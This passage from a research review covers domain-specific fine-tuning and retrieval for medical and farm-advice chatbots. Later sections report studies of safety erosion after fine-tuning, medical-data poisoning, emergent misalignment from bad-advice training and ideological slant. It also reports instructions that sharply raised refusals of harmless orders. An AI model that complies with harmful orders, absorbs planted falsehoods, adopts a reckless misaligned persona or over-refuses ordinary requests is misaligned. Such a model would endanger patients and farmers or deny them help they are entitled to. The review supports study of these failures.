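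Even that gain may be somewhat overstated. The 20 emergency questions also appeared word for word in the data the team used to choose settings, and the adapted versions had prescribed wording for emergencies. The reference answers came from the same collection that the retrieval versions searched, so the test partly measured agreement with that collection. If another hospital's guidance differed, a plain answer that followed it could have lost the point.

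The adapted versions also seemed to hallucinate less. On a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (severe), the plain model averaged 2.3 and the adapted versions 1.2 to 1.4. But the plain model's median score was 1, so a minority of bad answers raised its average. The average covers all 150 questions, including 30 unrelated ones, which may account for many of those bad answers.

Patients might notice differences in readability, which accuracy scores don't measure. On the routine questions, a standard readability formula put the plain model's answers at a school grade level of 10.5, the fine-tuned model's at 11.5 and the retrieval version's at 12.2. American guidance recommends grade six to eight for patient material. The version that combined fine-tuning and retrieval also scored 10.5, and its answers were less than a third as long as the plain model's.

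In the electrocardiogram study, Ahrens and colleagues had a Llama model write training questions from the same literature as the multiple-choice test. On the expert-checked part of that test, fine-tuning helped the smaller Llama more than the larger one, raising its score from 73.0% to 84.3%. With retrieval, the smaller model scored 85.0% and the larger one 86.5%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, the general-purpose model in the comparison, scored 81.7%. So a model small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers beat a large commercial one, at least on questions that resembled its training data.

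The ranking changed when a cardiologist wrote the questions. On the ten questions that asked for plain facts, the fine-tuned models gave no completely wrong answers, but Claude and the smaller Llama with retrieval got all ten right. The other 40 questions were harder and asked for lists or for relationships between findings. On these, the fine-tuned models did worse than their base models, and the larger Llama without any additions ranked level with Claude and both retrieval systems. Ahrens and colleagues suspect that the machine-written training questions were too simple and too alike. The test was small, with one cardiologist and 50 questions, but it is the only part of the study whose questions did not come from the training literature.

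The study also shows how the choice of measure can favour fine-tuning. Several automatic scores compare an answer with a reference answer, mostly by counting shared words. The fine-tuned models came first on these scores, while retrieval made both Llamas score lower than their own base models. Fine-tuning had taught the models to write like the reference answers, so they would score well on style whether or not they knew more. A language model also served as judge, and the human expert reviewed a sample of its verdicts on the fine-tuned models. Every answer it had accepted was correct, but so were nearly half of those it had rejected.

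### Hospital records that the web does not contain

The experiments so far used text that was public or close to it, but the strongest evidence for specialised training comes from a hospital's private files. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Oermann and Chen, 2025) describes Lang1, a family of models that a team at NYU Langone Health in New York trained from scratch on 627 billion tokens of web text and 80 billion tokens of notes about more than 11 million patients. The largest version has 7 billion parameters, but most of the results concern one with 1 billion.

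The team tested the models on five predictions from a patient's notes: whether the patient would return within 30 days, whether they would die in hospital, how long they would stay, their burden of chronic illness, and whether the insurer would refuse the claim. They scored the predictions by AUROC. For a yes-or-no question, this is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who did not. Guessing scores 50%, and a perfect ranking scores 100%. All the test notes were from 2024, after the period the pretraining corpus covered.

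Without fine-tuning, no model did well on more than one task. The best score for predicting deaths was 94.2%, but scores on the other four tasks ranged from 36.6% to 71.7%. Lang1 stayed near or below chance regardless of how many notes it was trained on. Training on notes had taught it to predict the next word of a note, but not how a note relates to what later happened to the patient.

After the team fine-tuned Lang1 on past cases with known outcomes, the one-billion-parameter version beat the best untuned model on every task, by 1.66 points on deaths and 23.66 on refused claims. The untuned models included DeepSeek R1, which is 671 times as large. The comparison is uneven, however, because only Lang1 had been trained on labelled cases. Jiang and colleagues also fine-tuned two general models on the same cases, and Lang1 still led by 3.64 to 6.75 points. One of them, Llama 3.2 1B, is about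 the same size as Lang1 and had been trained on nearly 30 times as much text, though presumably hardly any of it was hospital notes. This is the fairer of the two comparisons, because the other model has 70 billion parameters and the team had the resources to train only small added modules in it, while they trained all of Lang1's weights.

Some patients in the 2024 test had earlier records in Lang1's corpus, which could have inflated its scores. When the team removed those patients from the test, its score on readmissions rose slightly, from 76.5% to 77%. Lang1 also kept its advantage on records from a hospital in Boston, where it beat the smaller Llama by 0.6 to 9.6 points when both had the same fine-tuning.

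These results fit the idea that narrow text helps when the base model has not seen similar text. General models did best at predicting deaths, and medical textbooks describe the signs that a patient is dying. They did much worse at predicting refused insurance claims, which depend on the habits of insurers and billing offices, and Lang1's gain was largest there. Lang1 also predicted the text of the test's questions and answers better than the Llama models did, as measured by perplexity, and models that predicted this text better tended to score higher.

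The smaller Llama predicted Boston readmissions better after training on 362,259 New York cases than after training on 42,180 Boston cases, by 2.5 points. When the team cut the New York cases to the same number, the gap closed. Lang1, by contrast, did slightly better with the Boston cases. A model that is new to hospital notes seems to need a great many of them, from any hospital, before local detail helps much.

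Hospital notes may have helped because they were new to the models, because they were the same kind of text as the test, or both, and these studies can't separate the two explanations. PubMed articles were probably familiar to the models, and they also look nothing like a hurried note full of abbreviations. The electrocardiogram study gives some support to resemblance, because fine-tuning helped with questions in the style of the training data and not with others, although Llama may well have been trained on part of that literature already. The smaller Llama gained more than the larger one, which may point to novelty, because a small model probably retains less of its training data. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to train one copy of a model on unfamiliar articles and another on familiar notes, and test both on notes.

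Lang1 seems to have benefited from training on hospital notes, not from excluding other text. The team also trained versions on the notes alone, and adding web text did not significantly worsen the predictions.

In these tests, Lang1 read up to the first 512 tokens of a note and chose among lettered options. It is not a chatbot, and its scores do not show that it would advise a patient well. Pretraining the one-billion-parameter version took about 30 days on 64 specialised chips and cost roughly $180,000. A large hospital group can afford that, but pretraining also requires millions of notes, which few makers of medical chatbots have.

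### Safety after harmless fine-tuning

Developers train general-purpose models to refuse harmful requests, but later training can weaken those refusals. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Qi and colleagues compromised a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on a small number of malicious examples. Fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions, also compromised the safety training, so honest developers can cause this damage unintentionally. Other researchers have since found the same effect in models adapted to biomedicine, finance and law.

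Forgetting is the usual explanation, and refusals may be especially easy to forget. According to *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. If fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs trains a model to start every reply by answering the question, little of that training may be left to prevent harmful replies.

Adding even harmless text can weaken a model's safeguards. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that attempts to extract harmful answers from Llama 2 and Mistral succeeded more often after the models were trained on school mathematics, the sentiment of film reviews, or computer code.

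The results of medical training are more mixed. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) compared 14 medical models, including newer ones such as Meditron3 and Google's MedGemma, with their general counterparts. The study tested them with 270 harmful orders to a simulated robot in a hospital room, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give one patient another patient's medicine. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judged whether each response violated the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

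On average, the medical models violated them 3.4 percentage points less often than their counterparts, but the difference was not significant. Seven of the 14 medical models had lower rates. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. MedGemma's violation rate was higher in the version with 4 billion parameters and lower in the version with 27 billion. The label "medical" therefore does not indicate whether a model will refuse a dangerous order.

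This is compatible with the earlier findings, because many of the base models rarely refused in the first place. Most of the medical models derive from Llama, and every Llama model in the study violated the principles in more than 60% of cases. Among all 72 models that Nakao and Takemoto tested, the median violation rate was 72.8% for those with downloadable weights and 23.7% for commercial ones. A company that fine-tunes a commercial model therefore starts with far more refusals, and none of the 14 pairs shows how many would remain. The test also concerns openly harmful orders, so its violation rates don't show whether medical training makes a chatbot more likely to leave out a warning when a patient asks an innocent question.

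Larger and more recent models tended to be safer, so the choice of base model probably matters more here than the medical text. Standing instructions to behave responsibly helped only a little. When Nakao and Takemoto added them to the 17 models that had violated the principles most often, the average violation rate fell from 90.1% to 84.6%. The instructions also raised the smaller MedGemma's refusal rate for harmless orders from 7.0% to 96.3%, which a test using only harmful orders would have missed.

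## Tests of farm-advice chatbots built on curated sources

Few of a farmer's questions have the same right answer everywhere, unlike the exam questions used in most of the medical experiments. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) describes five farm chatbots that a project of the Gates Foundation and the German development agency GIZ tried out in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. The project's agronomists struggled to write non-trivial test questions with a single correct answer. How much fertiliser a plot needs depends on what grew there before and what the farmer has already applied. Which product to buy depends on what the farmer can find locally, what he can afford and which government subsidies he can get.

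### Local conditions and local knowledge

Rice growers in Bihar and western Kenya need different pest advice because they face different pests and different pesticide rules. Fanuel, Mahmoud and colleagues (2025), in *AgriRegion*, built a retrieval chatbot for North Carolina that takes location into account when it ranks documents:

score = (1 − α) × similarity of meaning + α × 1/(1 + *d*)

Here *d* is the normalised distance between the user and the region the document covers, and α (for instance 0.5) sets how much distance counts. Suppose a distant bulletin (*d* = 1) has a similarity of 0.9 to the question, and a local one (*d* = 0) has a similarity of 0.7. The distant bulletin scores 0.70 and the local one 0.85, so the local one ranks first. On 160 questions, Fanuel and colleagues report 10–20% fewer hallucinations than with leading general systems. But distance is only a rough substitute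 for local conditions. Pesticide rules change at the state border, but the score declines gradually with distance, so a farmer just inside Virginia could still get North Carolina's rule.

Accurate answers can also be of little use to farmers. In 2023, researchers from CGIAR, a global network of agricultural research centres, reported asking ChatGPT how Nigerian cassava farmers should control weeds. Koo writes in *Can we trust AI to generate agricultural extension advisories?* that the answers were not technically inaccurate, but some ignored the crop's growth stage and others recommended materials that small farmers might not be able to afford.

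A curated local corpus should help with all of this, but only if the developer can get the local knowledge. Most of the five teams that Collis and colleagues describe gathered between dozens and more than 100 sources. They had to find out which organisations held which material, negotiate for anything that was not public, and have qualified staff read even the public documents to remove wrong or outdated advice. The sources still did not cover some crops and lacked practical regional advice.

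Speech recognition and translation can introduce errors before the search begins. One system misrecognised a Hindi speaker's word for mushrooms, translated it as "mosquitoes" and searched for that, so the model never received the documents on mushrooms, however good they may have been.

### Training on single checked facts

*Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* describes how Digital Green, a non-profit that runs a chatbot called Farmer.Chat, had experts write down local knowledge. The team grouped real farmers' questions by similarity and gave priority to the roughly 20% of question types that made up 70% of the questions. Four experts then corrected a language model's answers and added details such as locally approved pesticides and planting dates for Bihar. They excluded answers that recommended banned pesticides or left out required safety instructions.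 The study used 11,966 questions with checked answers.

Software split each answer into "golden facts", each a single recommendation with the details a farmer needs to carry it out, such as giving rice a first dose of 60 kg of urea per hectare 21 days after transplanting. The software merged duplicates and flagged contradictions, and the experts reviewed the serious contradictions. The average answer produced about nine facts.

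The chatbot works in two stages. First, a model the team fine-tuned, usually OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini, answers the question with a bare list of facts. A second model, instructed not to change the agronomic advice, then turns the list into a friendly reply and adds safety precautions.

The scoring has three levels. The first assesses the reply by itself, checking whether the advice is specific (for instance, whether it names a crop, a time or a quantity) and using GPT-4o to rate qualities such as tone and safety from 1 to 5. The second level measures whether the reply addresses the question. The third compares the model's statements with the golden facts. Recall is the share of golden facts that the model gave, and precision is the share of its statements that match a golden fact. The third level also counts contradictions.

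These are some of the third-level results on 1,197 questions that the team had kept out of training:

| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini, not fine-tuned | 26.2% | 64.3% | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o Mini, 12,000 expert-checked examples | 50.3% | 53.3% | 51.8% |
| GPT-4o Mini, 62,000 mixed examples | 23.6% | 54.9% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4o Mini, 130,000 mixed examples | 43.8% | 66.2% | 52.7% |
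| Gemini 1.5 Pro, not fine-tuned | 42.1% | 56.2% | 48.2% |

Fine-tuning on the expert-checked examples nearly doubled recall, but precision fell by 11 points. A true statement lowers precision as much as a false one if the experts didn't write it down. With about nine golden facts per question, the scores imply that the number of unmatched statements in an average answer rose from about 1.3 to about 4, if each statement matches at most one golden fact. The paper reports that the total number of statements grew by only about 40%, which is hard to reconcile with these scores. The scores don't show how many of the unmatched statements are false. The team accepts the lower precision because it considers a missing dose or precaution riskier than a slightly imprecise addition. That seems right for a missing warning, but less so if the addition is another pesticide.

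On 200 pesticide questions, the full two-stage system gave longer answers than the untuned models but had a lower contradiction rate, 1.4% against 3.2%. That is about three cases against six, a difference that could easily be chance. Each version gave a dose more than double the recommended amount at most twice. The contradiction check covers only conflicts with a golden fact, such as a different dose or a "do" in place of a "do not". Its instructions do not count a different method for the same goal as a contradiction, so an unsuitable pesticide might be marked only as unmatched.

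The safety rating rose from 3.44 without the second stage to 4.10 with the best of the three models used for that stage. GPT-4o gave these ratings without checking replies against the golden facts. The ratings can therefore reflect missing precautions but are a poor test of whether the dose is right, so a reply that recommended ten times too much insecticide could still score well if it told the farmer to wear gloves.

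More training data did not reliably improve the model's recall of golden facts. With 62,000 examples, the model recalled fewer than it had before any fine-tuning, though recall recovered with 130,000. The larger sets included synthetic examples, and the team suspects that in the 62,000-example set these pulled the model away from the experts' answers but were too few to make up for their noise.

The choice of base model also mattered. Without fine-tuning, Gemini 1.5 Pro's F1 score was 11 points higher than GPT-4o Mini's. That difference is about three quarters of the gain from fine-tuning on the expert-checked examples.

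The fine-tuned model did worst on questions whose answers depend most on circumstances. Its average F1 score was 61.1% for irrigation but 44.6% for harvest timing, which varies with the crop variety, the weather and the market. For the harvest timing of vegetables, the score was 22.7%, though there was also little training data on vegetables.

Agronomists who compared answers without knowing which model wrote them preferred the fine-tuned version in 203 of 308 cases. They had to choose one answer each time, so some preferences may have been slight.

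The test questions came from the same collection as the training questions, and the same group of experts had checked the answers to both. The scores therefore measure how well a model learned to answer common questions from Bihar as these experts would. When the team used FActScore, a method that checks statements against Wikipedia, the fine-tuned model scored 0.68 and the original 0.72. The fine-tuned model may have scored lower because Wikipedia lacks facts about farming in Bihar or because the model makes more false statements, and the results don't show which. The study also didn't compare fine-tuning with retrieval.

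### Checking answers against textbook rules

*AgroLLM* (Ravindran, Skarga-Bandurova and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that retrieves passages from 19 agricultural textbooks and guides, totalling 5,296 pages, and automatically checks for impossible advice. Software extracted rules and numerical limits from these books, and people checked a random tenth of the limits. The system uses the rules to filter out or rank lower any passages that conflict with them, and to check the model's draft before the user sees it.

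A numerical violation is a figure in an answer that lies outside the limits taken from the books. For one question about how much nitrogen to apply to wheat at early tillering, when the plant starts to put out side shoots, plain retrieval gave 350 kg per hectare. The rule allowed at most 300 kg, so the checker returned the draft with a note about the limit, and the model changed its answer to 40–80 kg. The system can make up to three such attempts. Of the errors the team classified in plain retrieval, 41% were numerical violations and 18% were impossible states, such as a reading of 1.3 on a vegetation index that only goes up to 1.

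In the nitrogen example, an answer of 250 kg would have passed the limit, although it is more than three times the top of the recommended range. A limit wide enough for all of a crop's growth stages catches absurd figures but misses many plausible wrong ones. A limit that suits one region may also be wrong in another, and the corpus includes both Indian course material and a vegetable handbook for the southeastern United States.

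With the rules, GPT-4o Mini reached an accuracy of 95.2%, the study's headline result. With plain retrieval it reached 93.6%, so the rules added about eight correct answers out of 504. The weakest model, Mistral 7B, gained three points, from 73.8% to 76.8%. (The paper describes this as 4.07 percentage points, but that figure is the relative increase.)

Ravindran and colleagues compiled the questions themselves, largely by copying or paraphrasing questions from the textbooks in the corpus. They also included badly worded questions, questions that needed outside information, and material from a Malawian exam guide and a book on precision agriculture. For reference answers, they used passages the system had retrieved, along with a manual check against the books.

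Three experts gave each answer up to two points each for correctness, completeness, support in the retrieved passages, and consistency with the extracted rules. Half of the points were therefore for agreement with the corpus and its rules, which gives an advantage to a system that rewrites its answers until they satisfy the rules.

The questions on precision agriculture may indicate how well the chatbot handles material from outside its corpus, since they came from a book that is not among the paper's named sources. GPT-4o Mini scored 95% on them with the rules, 93% with plain retrieval and 89% in the simplest version, about the same as on the other topics. Its training data may already have covered most of this textbook agronomy.

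When the search finds no passage similar enough, AgroLLM answers from the model's memory and indicates that the answer has limited support. The published results are grouped by topic and do not separate these answers from the rest. Ravindran and colleagues do not present the system as a tool for farm decisions, and they say that location-specific advice is outside the study's scope.

### Farmer.Chat's usage records

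Records of real use give a better idea of how often a corpus falls short, because farmers don't choose their questions to match it. In *Farmer.Chat*, Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues (2024) reported on about a year of use of Digital Green's chatbot, which at the time retrieved from documents and video transcripts on more than 40 crops and kinds of livestock. By their count, it had reached more than 15,000 farmers in Kenya, India, Ethiopia and Nigeria and handled more than 300,000 questions, though their question counts by country add up to about 275,500. Some users were government advisers or lead farmers who passed the answers on. About a third of users asked nearly 80% of the questions.

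Farmer.Chat answered about 75% of the questions. Of the unanswered questions, 66% were on subjects it was supposed to cover but had too little information about, 11% were about unsupported crops or products, and 23% were unrelated to farming. So about one in five farming questions went unanswered because the material was missing, even though a specialised organisation had assembled the documents.

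Singh and colleagues used RAGAS to score the answers that farmers did receive. Nearly 80% scored high for faithfulness to the retrieved passages, and 67% scored high for relevance to the question. In one failure, a question about late blight in coffee got an answer about bacterial blight. The team found that RAGAS agreed closely with human judgement on 1,000 of their own queries, but it did not in the test reported in *The Deterministic Horizon*.

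The service, now called FarmerChat, has since passed a million downloads and 10 million queries, according to Devex's *AI for agriculture*. The research firm 60 Decibels has surveyed its users, including 450 farmers in Kenya, and its *Smallholder farmers are following AI recommendations* reports that most were new to digital advice and trusted the chatbot's guidance. Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026) cites a 2025 study by the firm in which 70% of farmers said they had applied the advice within 30 days. This figure measures uptake, so it would include a farmer who applied a wrong dose.

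### Evidence from farms

Farmers also need money and supplies to follow good advice. 60 Decibels surveyed more than 800 users of the five chatbots in Kenya and Bihar, and Collis and colleagues report that satisfaction was high. Half of those who had not applied the advice said they lacked the money or could not get the inputs. Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* reports a similar problem with FarmerChat, whose users sometimes cannot get the exact product it recommends, such as a particular brand of fertiliser.

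Small field studies have recorded some of the decisions farmers made. *Kissan-Dost* (2026) describes a chatbot linked to field sensors at two sites. The researchers only observed the farmers for the first 15 days, then gave them a dashboard for 15 days and the chatbot for the last 15. The farmers used the chatbot almost daily and acted on its advice, such as by postponing irrigation. But the chatbot always came last, so the study can't separate its effect from changes over the season.

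*Pezego-HITL* (2026) asked 36 farmers in Ghana about a system in which a government adviser checks the AI's draft. Most estimated that it had helped save most of their crop. The study had no comparison fields, so it can't show how much they would have lost without the system, and some of the benefit may have come from the adviser.

*Agri-SCHOLAR* (2026) used a crop simulator to compare yields and profits under the system's advice with those under the standard regional recommendations. The simulation covered 11 seasons of maize in two regions of South Asia, but it did not account for farmers running out of money for fertiliser.

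The evidence on older forms of digital advice is stronger. Devex's *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive* cites more than 15 randomised trials in eight countries and a meta-analysis that found higher yields overall, although text messages in India and videos in Burkina Faso had limited effects. These gains may not carry over to chatbots, which compose a new answer for each farmer, because the older services mostly deliver messages or videos that people prepare and can check in advance.

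One randomised trial now under way, registered by Abate (2025) as *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, covers 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya. A computer assigned 150 villages each to get Farmer.Chat, a motivational video, both or neither. Assigning whole villages limits the distortion from farmers sharing advice with their neighbours. The trial measures farmers' knowledge, practices, production and income, and runs until March 2027. It should show whether Farmer.Chat helps, but it can't show whether the curated sources are the reason, because no group gets a general-purpose chatbot.

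Two other registered trials measure yields or productivity. *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* tests FarmerChat in 317 villages and runs until the end of 2027. *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* tests an AI advice tool in 240 maize-growing villages in northern Nigeria and also records how much farmers spend on fertiliser.

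### What a fair test needs

A test whose questions are drawn from a chatbot's corpus misses the errors the chatbot makes on other questions. Farmer.Chat's records suggest that a fifth of real questions fall outside the corpus. If a chatbot facing that mix were right 95% of the time inside its corpus and 60% of the time outside (both invented figures), the test would show an error rate of 5%, but the rate in use would be 12%. A fair test therefore needs questions collected without looking at the corpus, with separate scores for those it covers and those it doesn't.

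Precision Development (PxD), which works with governments on digital advice for farmers, recommends adding real users' questions to a chatbot's test set when available. It wants experts to compile the reference answers for agronomy questions. A language model can then mark the chatbot's replies if an expert also marks a sample to check the model's marking. PxD still regards any such benchmark as an approximation, because local practice, climate and science keep changing. It considers a randomised trial or similar evaluation essential before anyone delivers a product at scale.

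Test questions should also be local. In *Beyond the model*, published by the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), Kpodo, Jagannath and colleagues argue that a question about a specific local pest is more valuable than one about general biology. They also want tests to measure how a model handles uncertainty and ambiguous questions, which are common in farming. Even among Farmer.Chat's most active users, only 53% of questions were clear by the team's automatic score, and one user wrote only "Coffee spraying". The best reply is probably to ask which pest or disease the farmer means, but a test that compares each reply with one reference answer would mark that as a failure.

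Average scores can hide differences between users. Collis and colleagues report a survey in which about a third of farmers did not find the information easy to understand, and the problem was more common among those with less schooling. Because 30% of the respondents had a degree or similar qualification, the average small farmer may have more trouble than the survey suggests. Kpodo and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by gender and social group. They also describe a PxD app whose users tapped the text labels instead of the icons and so missed the buttons for prices and language, a problem that an accuracy score would not have revealed.

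The questions also have to be hard enough to tell systems apart. Collis and colleagues compiled 114 questions with agronomists in Kenya and India, some of them drawn from 28,896 that farmers had asked the chatbots. They put the questions to several language models, and the agronomists rated all of the models highly, with no statistically significant differences. If models already do this well on a set of questions, there is little room to show that a curated corpus improves them.

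## Experiments with false or slanted training data

The farm chatbots drew on material that agronomists had tried to make accurate. A corpus can also contain falsehoods, or be slanted even if every statement in it is true. In a retrieval system, a false passage mostly affects the answers that use it, but training a model on false text could also harm its answers to unrelated questions.

### False medical text

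In 2025 Alber and colleagues at NYU Langone Health published an experiment with false training data in *Nature Medicine*. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary by AHRQ, the US government's healthcare research agency, says that they planted false medical information in a popular training dataset and found that even a small amount could produce harmful models. NYU Langone puts the amount at as little as 0.001% of the training data. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful answers to adversarial prompts (questions written to provoke bad answers) rose by 4.8%. Scores on standard benchmarks did not change.

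The scores may have stayed the same because an exam covers a whole field. A model can learn falsehoods about a few topics and still answer nearly every question as before. Many exams are also multiple choice, and a model may pick the right option but produce harmful text when it writes freely. A developer who judges a new medical model by its exam score could therefore miss the damage.

*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* points out that inaccurate or outdated web pages can also bias a model, even when nobody has planted falsehoods. It adds that having experts screen a whole training set is impractical and far too expensive.

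A small curated corpus has an advantage here, because people can read it. Digital Green's experts checked the answers to nearly 12,000 questions. But checking the new corpus does nothing about falsehoods that the base model has already learned. A single mistake also makes up more of a small set. One false pair among the 600 that the surgical team's experts wrote would be 0.17% of the set, more than 160 times the share in the NYU experiment. (One pair is also far less text, so the comparison doesn't show how much harm it would do.)

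Alber and colleagues proposed checking a model's answers instead of its training data. Their method uses biomedical knowledge graphs, which are databases of established relations between things such as drugs and diseases. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Harmful answers are presumably rarer in everyday use than in such a test, in which case a larger share of the flags would be false alarms. Because the method compares individual statements with a database, it would probably overlook a missing warning, or a series of true statements that all favour one product.

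### Bad advice on one subject and bad conduct on others

Training a model on bad examples from one subject can also make it behave badly on others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. This happened in 20% of its answers to eight selected questions and 6% of its answers to a broader set of 48. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. Turner and colleagues (2025) produced misaligned models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice on extreme sports.

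In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe advice about cars, careers or education. They then asked each copy 44 questions. Some were requests for opinions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Others required urgent and correct advice, for instance about a child who might have swallowed a button battery. Another AI model rated the answers from 0 to 9 for alignment with human values, and the team counted answers scoring below 3 as misaligned.

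Before this training, more than 95% of OLMo's answers were aligned. Afterwards, more than 40% were misaligned, regardless of which of the three subjects the bad advice covered. Misaligned answers were more common on questions about safety, so a chatbot that learned bad career advice could be dangerous to someone who asks it about chest pressure. The ten other models the team tested, from the Qwen and Llama families, also became misaligned.

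About 300 of the examples were enough for the full effect. But these copies were trained only on bad advice, so a few hundred bad answers might not do the same in a large and otherwise sound corpus. When Paulo and colleagues removed the fifth of the career advice that contributed most to misalignment, the rate fell only from about 45% to about 40%. When they removed the fifth that contributed least, it rose to almost 55%. The most influential examples tended to be overconfident and plainly wrong, but neither quality predicted an example's influence well.

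Researchers have proposed two kinds of explanation for the spread. One is that the model infers from the training examples what kind of person is writing. Thousands of confidently wrong answers suggest a reckless adviser, and a model that starts to write like one will do so on every subject. The other is that training adjusts whichever weights help the model reproduce the bad examples, and some of those weights happen to affect other behaviour too.

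Nadaf looked for a representation of the reckless character in Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, before any training on bad data. Nadaf gave the model the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, any difference in the model's internal activity had to come from the description of the speaker. The differences followed a largely shared pattern across four unrelated subjects.

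The next step was to fine-tune the model on bad advice while blocking this pattern. Blocking it reduced the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size left the share at 27.5%. Adding the pattern to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

This is good evidence that something like a character exists in the model before the bad training, and that the training draws on it. It is weaker evidence about how specific the pattern is, because blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the bad advice. Nadaf may have removed the model's capacity to play any bad character. The results also come from one model, and the contrast that Betley and colleagues found did not reappear in it. Copies trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time,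 compared with 4.5–8.0% for copies trained on the same code with an educational purpose.

The content of the advice mattered. Training on a mixture of bad data from four subjects led to misalignment in 26.9% of answers, compared with 1.0% for a harmless mixture of the same size and variety. Repairing a model afterwards was also harder than preventing the problem. Blocking the pattern in a finished model removed only about a third of the misalignment, and three attempts to edit it out of the weights failed. Checking the advice before training is therefore safer for a developer than relying on a later fix.

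Openly bad advice is easy to detect. In one test, Paulo and colleagues mixed equal amounts of good and bad advice, and an existing safety classifier separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 99.98%. But such a classifier would have little to detect in a slanted corpus of true statements.

### Accurate answers with a slant

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) tested the effects of narrow training data by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on sets of 50 to 200 questions and answers, each set about a single subject. An expert could defend the answers in every set except one, which was deliberately false. All the sets passed OpenAI's moderation check for training data.

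Three of the sets contained answers to the same 200 economics questions, one set right-leaning, one left-leaning and one balanced. One question asked what a government should tax. The right-leaning answer argued that taxes on capital and profits do great economic damage, and preferred taxes on consumption. The left-leaning answer argued that capital income is concentrated at the top, so a progressive system has to tax it. The balanced answer weighed efficiency, fairness and administrative cost. A Claude model wrote all three answers at once, in dry academic prose, under instructions to avoid parties, politicians and moral language. The training data contained only the questions and answers, not those instructions.

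The researchers then asked the models about other subjects, from criminal justice to holiday planning. Each model answered each question five times, and GPT-4.1 judged the answers on a scale that they converted to run from 0 (strongly right-leaning) to 1 (strongly left-leaning). For each question,

shift = average score after fine-tuning − average score before

A category's shift is the average of the shifts on its questions. For example, GPT-4.1 originally averaged 0.65 on criminal justice. Training on right-leaning economics lowered this by 0.32, to about 0.33, although the economics set contained nothing about crime. What the paper calls the breadth of the effect increases with the number of categories that shift significantly.

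The right-leaning set moved all ten political and cultural categories to the right, by 0.20 on average, and the left-leaning set moved all ten to the left by the same amount. Control questions about hobbies and practical skills moved by 0.02 and 0.05. Rewriting the economics answers in a chatbot's usual friendly tone weakened the effect but did not remove it.

Training could cause a shift like this, or the model might already associate right-leaning economics with right-leaning views on crime, so that a few examples would be enough to produce the shift. To find out, Graham and colleagues used few-shot prompting, which places a few examples in the model's input without changing its weights. They gave the original GPT-4.1 five random question-and-answer pairs from a training set and told it to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics. They repeated this with five different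 draws of examples. They call the difference between the shift from fine-tuning and the shift from prompting "amplification".

On new economics questions, prompting worked almost as well as fine-tuning. On the ten other categories, the result depended on whether the examples leaned left or right. Five left-leaning examples produced an average shift of about 0.15, roughly three quarters of the shift from fine-tuning. Five right-leaning examples produced almost no average shift (0.01), and on criminal justice they moved the model to the left by 0.11. Graham and colleagues recommend few-shot prompting as a quick way to preview what a dataset will do. For the right-leaning economics set, that preview would have wrongly suggested that fine-tuning would have little effect outside economics.

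### The food-safety and supplement experiments

The team tested safety more directly with health advice. They had a model answer 100 questions about food safety in three ways: scientifically, accurately but in the voice of a wellness magazine, and falsely. One question was about how fast bacteria grow in food. The scientific answer gave growth rates at different temperatures. The wellness answer gave the same danger zone of 40 to 140°F, but in terms of keeping food "wholesome" and protecting its "integrity". The false answer was that people should trust their senses over a thermometer.

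Another set consisted of 50 answers from a seller of food supplements. According to the paper, research supports every claim in them, and every dose falls within the range studied. However, the seller stresses whatever favours the product and ends each answer by inviting the customer to buy. In one answer, the seller tells a customer with dull skin that the evidence for collagen is decent and the effect modest, and offers to send a pouch.

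The researchers then wrote 40 messages from users with dangerous beliefs or plans, such as skipping chemotherapy or cutting down on insulin. GPT-4.1 scored how firmly each reply pushed back. A score of 0 means full agreement with the user, 0.5 to 0.7 means a gentle correction, and 0.7 to 0.9 means a clear one. The table also shows accuracy on GSM8K, a standard collection of school mathematics problems.

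| Training data | Pushback | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 0.74 | 94.6% |
| Food safety, scientific | 0.82 | 94.2% |
| Food safety, accurate in a wellness voice | 0.58 | 94.5% |
| Food safety, false | 0.10 | 78.4% |
| Supplement marketing | 0.59 | 95.5% |
| Economics, right-leaning | 0.82 | 94.1% |
| Business finance, right-leaning | 0.51 | 94.7% |
| Business finance, balanced | 0.67 | 95.1% |

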